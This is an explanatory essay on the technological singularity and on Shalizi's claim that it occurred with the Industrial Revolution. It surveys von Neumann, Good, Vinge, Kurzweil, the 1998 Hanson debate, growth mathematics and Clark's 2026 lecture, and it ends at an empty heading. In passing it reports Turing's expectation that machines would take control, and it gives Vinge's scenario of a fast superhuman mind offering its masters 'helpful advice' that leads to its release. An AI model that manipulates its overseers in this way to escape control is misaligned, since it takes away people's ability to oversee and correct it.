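# The technological singularity and the claim that it began with the Industrial Revolution

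## What does "singularity" mean when applied to history?

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history at which technological change becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that life before it is no longer a guide to life after it. Most people who use the phrase place it in the present or future and expect intelligent machines to cause it. A smaller group places it in the past, in the Industrial Revolution. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is no longer well defined, for example because its value approaches infinity.

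### Von Neumann's remark

The best-known early use of the word for human history comes from a conversation with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1957) recorded it in the draft of a memorial article, which the American Mathematical Society published in 1958 as *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam wrote that the conversation was about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which made it seem that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in the form people knew. Ulam paraphrases the conversation and does not make clear who chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

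The remark may only be about ordinary progress speeding up. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had begun in the mid-eighteenth century and was now running into the finite size of the Earth. He argued that faster technology had done little to shorten the time human undertakings take, which depends mostly on human reaction times and habits. Instead, it had enlarged the territory each undertaking covered. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to stand alone as military units, and nuclear weapons completed the process. In this account, cheaper energy, easier control and quicker communication produce the crisis without any new kind of mind. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) likewise judged, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that von Neumann was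 "still thinking of normal progress".

But the same essay supports reading the remark as a prediction of a break. Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and he wrote that nobody could say how it would end or what would follow. He argued that for two centuries, expansion into new territory had absorbed the tensions that technology created, and that this remedy was gone once the territory ran out. On this account, a smooth process causes an abrupt change, so evidence of steady acceleration does not settle whether a break is coming.

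In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function has no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to almost any value. If von Neumann meant the term in this sense, he was picturing a future that can't be extrapolated from the past, more than one in which some quantity becomes infinite. But the word "essential" is weak evidence, because it comes from Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam goes straight on to recall von Neumann's fondness for ironic comments on history in mathematical terms.

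### Infinity, horizon and change of regime

The term has since become even looser. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings in use. Questions about history require distinguishing three senses.

The most literal meaning is infinity. Some growth formulas have a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which the quantity they describe becomes infinite. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the word strictly in this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for a curve that climbs past every finite level before a particular date.

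A singularity can also mean a horizon past which prediction fails. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used similar language in the nineteenth century, comparing a "singular point" in human affairs to a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible nudge decides which valley one descends into. Vinge described an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers hit when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

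Finally, the word can mean a change of regime, after which the rules that described the old system no longer apply. Sandberg gives biological parallels such as the evolution of multicellular life, in which smaller systems merged into a larger one with its own level of control.

Something can be a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. A population could follow a formula towards infinity for centuries while everyone correctly forecast the next year's figure. Maxwell's watershed involves no acceleration. A horizon depends on when the observer lives. Nobody in 1750 could have described the world of 1900, but any historian can now. A change of regime leaves a record that people can examine afterwards. No economy has ever produced infinite output, so anyone who says that the singularity has already happened, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi does of the Industrial Revolution, must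 mean a change of regime or a horizon that we have since passed.

Public argument usually mixes the different senses of "singularity". In November 2026, two days after the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defined the singularity as AI far surpassing human abilities and speeding up technological development. That definition includes both a level of ability and a rate of change, but LeCun's objection concerned only the level of ability.

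### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided singularity thinking into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating Change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the future will bring more of it than the recent past suggests. The strong form adds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky assigns to Vinge, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. Its strong form claims that nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being equally smart. The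 Intelligence Explosion school, which follows the statistician I. J. Good, holds that if technology can produce smarter minds, those minds can produce still smarter ones. In its strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old curve once faster minds were doing the work. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also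 conflict with each other, since saying that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the supposedly unpredictable period.

An older definition places the singularity at the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows. Yudkowsky asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition. His objection is fair, although historians could at least look for a peak in the rate of change. Of his three schools, only Accelerating Change makes a claim about the centuries before computers, namely that change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago.

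### The arithmetic of growth

A growth rate is the amount a quantity gains in a year, divided by its current size. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so 1 percent growth doubles a quantity in 70 years and 2 percent in 35. The economist David Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. By the same rule, it grew about 3.7 percent a year (70 divided by 19).

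The choice of quantity matters because growth in total output can slow while output per person keeps growing at the same rate. Total output equals the number of people multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Roodman reports that output per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year. Population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its average rate in both decades, growth in total output fell from about 4.6 percent a year to 2.4 percent.

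In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that for most of history, new knowledge about growing wheat or raising sheep ultimately meant more people, with little improvement in how well they lived. Total output could therefore accelerate while output per person barely changed. Two people looking at the same centuries can reach opposite conclusions about whether growth was speeding up if one uses total output and the other uses output per person.

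Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. The doubling time stays fixed for ever. Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that itself keeps rising, so the doublings get shorter. One equation covers the exponential case and the most important super-exponential one:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the quantity, such as world population or gross world product, t is time, and dy/dt is the speed at which y is increasing at a given moment. The constant s sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. When B is zero, the growth rate is s at any size, and growth is exponential. When B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with y, and each doubling of y multiplies that rate by 2^B.

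B might be positive for human societies because people share ideas, an argument Roodman traces to the scientists who applied the equation to world population in 1960. Imagine two islands whose populations each grow at 2 percent. If the islanders never interact, the combined population also grows at 2 percent, and B is zero. If they copy one another's inventions, the combined population can grow faster than either did alone. Interaction can also slow growth when people compete for limited land.

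If B is above zero, the solution reaches infinity after 1/(B × the starting annual growth rate) years. When B = 1 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, this takes 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, rather than the 35 it would take at a constant 2 percent, because the growth rate climbs from 2 to 4 percent along the way. The next two doublings take 12.5 and 6.25 years. The table compares this path with constant growth of 2 percent.

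| Size (start = 1) | Growth rate when B = 1 | Year reached when B = 1 | Year reached at a constant 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 35 |
| 4 | 8% | 37.5 | 69 |
| 8 | 16% | 43.75 | 104 |
| 16 | 32% | 46.9 | 139 |
| 1,024 | 2,048% | 49.95 | 347 |

On a hyperbolic path that starts at 2 percent growth a year, the growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and the tenth about 18 days. However many doublings there are, their times never add up to more than 50 years, so the quantity grows without limit as year 50 approaches. Constant growth at 2 percent has no such date. The quantity doubles every 35 years, and in year 50 it is only 2.7 times its starting size. But the hyperbolic path spends its first 25 years at growth rates between 2 and 4 percent, and someone living through them would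 see nothing that looked like an explosion.

### What the formula is good for

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite, and Sandberg finds few, if any, who think so. Resources are finite. Even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth. Feedback also takes time, because someone has to build a factory or train an inventor before either can contribute to the next round of growth. Ord shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time and adds a finite amount, however large, the quantity stays finite at every date.

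Super-exponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of y, so that dy/dt = y·log(y), y eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. To show a finite-time singularity, a historian therefore needs evidence that growth rates rose steeply enough with size, not just that they rose.

Some economists have treated a predicted infinity as a reason to reject a model. Sandberg describes growth theorists who insisted that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date. Of the simple formulas they considered, only exponential growth met both conditions. Sandberg objects that this test requires a simplified model to hold for all time, which seems unwarranted. Ord makes the same point by comparison with biologists, who use exponential curves for young populations even though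 crowding eventually makes their growth level off. A hyperbola might likewise fit one period of history better than an equally simple alternative and explain why growth was speeding up.

The date of infinity is much less reliable than the fit. In the worked example, changing B from 1 to 0.5 moves it from year 50 to year 100. At most, the date marks a time before which the formula must fail, along with the conditions that made it work. This connects infinity to the change of regime. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, regard such singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition". The equation doesn't show what the transition will be. Roodman allows for a great increase in output, most plausibly through AI, but also for a collapse if growth destroys some resource it depends on. Growth might also level off.

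### Two claims about when history breaks

One claim, called the machine singularity, is that a break in history will come when humans create minds more intelligent than their own, probably machines. The claim is about what will cause the break, so a long run of steady economic growth beforehand would not refute it.

The other claim, that the break came with the Industrial Revolution, has two versions. The first, the past-singularity view, is that the transformation ran through the long nineteenth century and is over. The second, the continuing-acceleration view, is that the world entered a period of acceleration in the eighteenth century and is still in it. The two versions differ most in their predictions for frontier economies, which are at the leading edge of technology and so cannot grow by copying richer ones. Their growth rates should still be rising if the transformation continues,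 but should have stopped rising if it is over.

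## What is the argument for a singularity caused by machines smarter than humans?

The argument for a machine singularity is that once machines are better than people at designing machines, they can improve themselves, and progress will then far exceed anything people could achieve alone. This argument does not depend on economic history.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces an early form of the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

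### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can, and could design machines better than itself.
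4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Much of the paper is about the brain, because he believed designers would first have to understand more about how people think.

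Step 3 has a gap. If a machine is better at design than its makers, it could have designed itself, since they did. But designing something better than itself is harder, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the machine could do it. Good's argument needs a further premise, which he left unstated, that each improvement raises the machine's ability at least as much as it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

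Yudkowsky once gave a numerical example of the favourable case, which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In the example, computers as capable as human researchers take over computer research and double their own speed in two years. Because they now work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series finishes within four years. This result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

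The economist Robin Hanson objected that hardware research had not followed the favourable case. He said, without figures to hand, that many more people were working on it than 50 years earlier but doubling times had not shortened in proportion. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that his example was meant to illustrate feedback and left out improvements in the quality of thought. Both points are reasonable. Hanson's evidence shows that the missing premise can fail, but it comes from a period when researchers had better tools but the same brains.

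The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond human level, in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. This requires improvement to stay easy enough only from human ability to a level well above it, not indefinitely.

### Vinge's break

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, turned Good's runaway into a claim about history. He published a short version in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and developed it at length in his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

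Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. A large network of computers might "wake up", together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. A later list in 3:AM's *time will tell* adds a "Digital Gaia", a superhuman being formed by the microprocessors embedded in everyday objects. Vinge suspected that joining people to computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved.

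Having several possible routes makes the event harder to rule out, but the routes are not independent. All the routes in the 1993 essay except the biological one rely largely on better computer hardware. Vinge extended the hardware trend to estimate when the event would happen, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge compared the speedup he expected from machines with the one that human thought brought. Other animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would create an era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

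This comparison does not need the premise that Good left out, because a move to faster simulation would speed up progress once even if the machines never improved themselves. But it is an analogy with a single earlier case, and it can't be used to estimate how large the next jump would be or when it would come.

### Why superhuman minds are essential

Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", citing *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted an end of progress. In a 1998 reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Vinge argued that even if people learned to build things molecule by molecule, their tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. On this view, the limits of the human mind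 eventually constrain every other technology.

By this standard the Industrial Revolution was not a singularity, because it gave people vastly more power and goods without improving their brains.

Damien Sullivan, who took part in the email debate with Finney and colleagues, thought that this missed what organisations can do. No one person is said to understand a Boeing 747 completely, yet companies design and build them, because language, money, writing and law allow many people to think together. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened or people were living in it. Vinge recalled an audience member making a similar point at an AI conference in 1982, saying that one version of the singularity, in which people and their machines form a single larger being, took place centuries ago.

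Whether a company counts depends partly on a distinction Vinge drew in his 1993 essay between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. Vinge's example was a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to the prisoner's release. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's. Running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably not produce any human insight.

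Weak superhumanity is enough to make progress much faster, but people could in principle follow the results if they had the time. Only strong superhumanity could put the future beyond human understanding, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

### Signs that it is not coming

Vinge also described what he would expect to see if the singularity were not going to happen. Computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful machines, but no smarter-than-human intelligence would emerge. Progress would end, though many would see the period as a golden age.

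He could think of several reasons for such an outcome. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and they might be right. The brain might also do far more computing than most researchers assumed. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while others suspected that the capability of single neurons might make the gap as large as 10 billion. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years.

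By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. Half in jest, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in hardware would then only double the gain in software, and every attempt to build a very large and complex system would fail.

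If programmers kept treating software as deterministic engineering, he would bet on stagnation. If they began to get results from powerful hardware with non-deterministic methods closer to biology, he would take it as a sign that the singularity was probably coming. Developers have since moved toward such methods by training large AI models on data instead of writing out the rules the models follow. Two of his other signs were the automation of increasingly high-level work and lasting unemployment because machines had taken jobs and no new sector had absorbed the workers.

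### The singularity in fiction

Writers of hard science fiction were among the first to run into Vinge's "opaque wall", because they had to say what future technology would do. They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but now even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a time after humans had lost their dominance.

Vinge's own novels get round the wall by keeping the superhumans out of view. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers sealed in stasis fields skip past the crucial period and find the Earth empty, with no agreed explanation of where everyone went. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature limit intelligence in some regions of the galaxy. Vinge said his stories set in one of these regions, the Slow Zone, explore a future without a singularity. In them, technical progress runs out within a few hundred years,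 and people look back on the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams".

Charles Stross took the opposite approach in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of one family through the singularity. Machine minds take apart the inner planets to make computing material and develop an economy in which unmodified humans cannot compete. The family moves to the edges of the solar system and beyond. The novel shows what the most advanced minds do to everyone else, but not what those minds think or experience.

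### Kurzweil's smooth curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar prediction by extending a trend. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Better tools make it quicker to build better tools, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over. His main example was computing, which went through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before integrated circuits. The amount of computing that a dollar could buy rose throughout.

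He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the rate doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the century contains 20 + 40 + 80 + ... + 10,240 years of progress, or about 20,500 in total.

Kurzweil also argued that the exponential growth of computing was itself speeding up exponentially. Even that curve is finite at every date and has no obvious break, so in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used a threshold to date the singularity. He chose 2045 as the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing.

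Vinge also used the hardware trend, but only to estimate when the break would come. He thought old models would stop working at that point, so the trend could not show what would come after. Kurzweil saw the singularity as a later part of the same curve that describes the past, and he expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. They also disagreed about what would happen without superhuman minds. Vinge thought progress would stall because human intelligence was the bottleneck. Kurzweil thought new technologies would keep replacing exhausted ones, as they always had, and that this process would itself produce superhuman intelligence.

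Alexander Chislenko, a theorist of future technology, complained in 1998 that people pay most attention to whichever trend is just about to peak. Forecasters had projected population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by the time each slowed down they had moved on to something else. Vinge accepted the general point, but thought that computing deserved special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. That defence relies on a causal claim that the trend alone could not establish.

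### Is the other side unknowable?

Chislenko's complaint was one of 13 comments that Hanson collected. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to respond to Vinge because conversations on the subject rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. Vinge replied to each comment, and two weeks of open debate by email followed in September 1998.

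Critics most often attacked Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be unknowable, though he had expected most critics to doubt that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, by the philosopher Max More, quotes a 1997 conversation in which Vinge illustrated the claim with a comparison he liked to use. Someone with a time machine could bring Mark Twain to 1997 and explain in a day or two how everything worked, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless", and people after the singularity would be in the goldfish's position.

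The example is about explanation more than prediction. Twain could not have foreseen 1997, but he could have understood it once he got there. Vinge could therefore accept that earlier technological revolutions surprised everyone and still deny that they were singularities.

Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they have no capacity for abstract thought. Humans have general-purpose language and reasoning, so they should be able to understand a greater mind in outline, if slowly. Hal Finney, a software developer, thought that even much simpler creatures do better than the analogy suggests. Finney and his colleagues heard that insects do not understand humans, but that butterflies avoid them successfully, and lice and cockroaches live very well off them. Humans might likewise be able to predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that affected them most. The physicist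 Michael Nielsen pointed out that science already rules some things out. For example, it is very unlikely that any mind could send signals faster than light.

Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in a good way rather than a bad one, because nobody could foresee the consequences of present actions.

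Vinge conceded much of the argument. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past. He had also come to find a less alien kind of superhuman plausible, one whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but whose enormous unconscious system supplied extraordinarily good intuitions. He agreed that speculation was worthwhile, and said that if the transition was slow, speculating about it would be a matter of life and death.

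Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was only a horizon, which would recede as people became more intelligent and could see further. Vinge accepted this for anyone who became superhuman, but he doubted that such a being would still be the same person. He wrote that a four-cell embryo develops into a child, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had moved on to better things.

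After these concessions, unknowability became a matter of degree and no longer sharply separated the machine singularity from earlier changes. The argument that it was distinct had to rely more on the claim that the change would be exceptionally fast.

### Why would it happen so fast?

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving technology. But Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size could take a few years.

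Hanson read the comparison with natural selection as a claim that faster processors produce faster progress, and he thought economic history contradicted it in two ways. The rate of progress had risen enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although the speed of human brains had not changed. Since then, computers had become vastly faster, but economic growth had not increased much.

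Finney suggested that there might be a threshold. Computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, but if their power kept growing, they would do most of it within a few decades. In reply, Hanson calculated that this might make the economy double about every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. Such an economy would grow by 41 percent a year, about eleven times the average growth rate of gross world product between 2000 and 2019.

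Several of the commentators doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that smarter or faster workers make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't make it grow faster afterward. More pointed out that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Sandberg thought that modern technology draws on too many specialities for a small group to get far ahead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

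Vinge had an answer to Sandberg. He wrote that one sign of an approaching singularity would be that the most effective research organisations no longer had crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. If machines can supply the missing specialists, a project with few human members could still have as much expertise as a nation. He also expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure soon, and so not to depend on humans. That is a weaker reply to More, because these beings would first have to build the infrastructure, and extra minds do not shorten an experiment that has to run for a year.

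When asked for his own odds, Vinge said a very rapid takeoff was most likely. The next most likely outcome was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of those changes but would not defend them. The complaint about speed was largely fair, since Vinge had offered an analogy but no estimate. Vinge did say that a slow transition would be much safer, and that he hoped for one.

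### Clark's claim that it has begun

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers, "The singularity is here." He was giving the Per Jacobsson lecture in Bangkok, during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes a future that researchers and novelists had long predicted, in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that humans find it hard to keep up. Clark also quoted two passages from Vinge's 1993 essay.

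Clark used "singularity" to mean a change of pace, and nothing in his lecture becomes infinite. He called the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, but he offered forecasts rather than treating the future as unknowable. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that in one of them, an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, US GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. If both figures are in the same year's dollars, GDP would grow a little over 9 percent a year for four years. A later issue of Clark's newsletter again defines the singularity by the rate of technological and scientific progress.

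His evidence came from the preceding months. Researchers had used AI to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in many cases the core insights came from the AI. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment without help. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. The newsletter later also cited a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A system running an unreleased Anthropic model completed the proof on the third day of its run.

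These results support Good's second step, since machines now do some of the intellectual work of making better machines. Clark saw the most obvious change in software, where Vinge had feared that progress would stall. The lecture is more cautious than its headline about the premise that Good left out. Clark acknowledged that for half a century most countries had employed more and more researchers while each achieved less, as if ideas were getting harder to find. He responded with the idea of multiplying the researchers, noting that it had taken almost 40 years to produce one Jack Clark and asking what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of him at once.

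It is not yet known whether that would outweigh the growing difficulty of research, but Clark predicted that the pace of science as a whole would rise "in the coming years". His claim that the singularity is here therefore means that its cause is in place and its first effects are visible, but most of the acceleration is still to come. Vinge's definition also requires that greater-than-human minds drive the progress. A definition based on pace alone would also cover the Industrial Revolution, which sped up technological progress without any new kind of mind.

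## Why do some say the singularity has already happened?

If faster change is enough for a singularity, the Industrial Revolution is an obvious candidate. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity has happened, that people call it "the industrial revolution" or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the close of 1918. (In physics, a past light cone contains every event that could have influenced the present.) He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" that he had held for years.

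He lists six things that people expect of the coming singularity and writes "Check" after each. He hardly argues for any of them and names almost no events, so a reader has to supply the history.

### Matching the predictions

The list starts with technology that grows exponentially yet so unpredictably that even geniuses can't extrapolate it far ahead. The economist William Stanley Jevons, for example, calculated in *The Coal Question* (1865) how fast Britain's coal use was growing and warned that the country's progress would end as coal became more expensive. He dismissed petroleum as a substitute because the supply was too small and uncertain. Friedrich Nietzsche was more cautious, remarking that the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph were premises whose "thousand-year conclusion" nobody had yet dared to draw (quoted in *Awaiting the owl*, Patrick Nielsen Hayden's 2010 post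 about Shalizi's argument).

Shalizi then lists a huge and disorienting change in human life, including in ecology, ways of thinking and social organisation. The 1851 census of England and Wales found slightly more people in towns than in the countryside. Many of the townspeople had come from villages where daylight and the seasons set the working day, and now worked by a factory clock.

Railways and the telegraph brought about the "annihilation" of the old limits of space and time. Until 1866, news crossed the Atlantic no faster than a ship, which took more than a week, except for a few weeks in 1858 when an early cable worked. The cable that opened in 1866 carried messages in minutes.

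Shalizi also looks for people who embrace a fusion of humans and machines. Factory workers had little choice about keeping pace with a steam engine, so the Italian poet F. T. Marinetti is a better example. His Futurist manifesto of 1909 declared a racing car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue, and he soon wrote of people merging with their motors. The match is weak, because a poet's enthusiasm for engines is very different from the intimate links between people and computers that Vinge had in mind.

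### Systems that calculate without thinking

Shalizi's central claim is that the nineteenth century created "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". He means the market system and modern bureaucracies, public and private.

The Chicago grain trade illustrates Shalizi's point. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell describe it in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), drawing on the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. The grades made a national market possible by leaving out most details of each farmer's crop. But the owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because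 the scheme looked purely technical.

Prices similarly condense a body of knowledge too large for any one brain to hold. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) takes its explanation of this from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how anyone mines it.

People can carry out a calculation together without any of them understanding it. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, first ran their theorem-proving program in January 1956. Their computer had not arrived, so Simon gathered his wife, his three children (the youngest was nine) and some graduate students, and gave each person a card with one part of the program on it. They proved the theorems by following their cards.

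Markets and states likewise "actually run on human beings", as Shalizi put it in *On Shoggothim* (2023). The people inside them are intelligent, but Shalizi does not think the systems themselves have the kind of intelligence people experience. Farrell adds that these systems can't make choices on their own behalf, although they show tendencies that nobody can trace to any particular person's wishes.

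Shalizi calls the last item on his list a "drive" to expand because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. A firm that produces more cheaply takes customers from its rivals, who must copy it or close, whether or not anyone wants the whole industry to change. Bureaucratic systems spread too. On 18 November 1883, the railway companies of North America replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones so that their timetables would agree. Most towns reset their clocks to match, although the US Congress did not make the zones law until 1918.

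But markets and bureaucracies are much older than the Industrial Revolution. One of Nielsen Hayden's commenters placed the singularity in Sumer 5,000 years ago, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy ancient. The scale of markets and bureaucracies changed in the nineteenth century. Farrell describes earlier markets as mostly local, places where everyone knew everyone, and says that they congealed into one vast system. Such growth can amount to a change of regime, but it has no obvious start or end date.

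Shalizi does not explain why he chose 1918. Several of Nielsen Hayden's commenters, including the novelist Charles Stross, agreed that the First World War was the turning point. They cited mostly political evidence, such as the number of kings who lost their thrones, which is not on Shalizi's list.

Shalizi ends by asking why science fiction still puts the singularity in the future. He tentatively answers with Hegel's line that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. On this account, science fiction writers imagine as still to come something that has already happened.

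### DeLong on work and necessity

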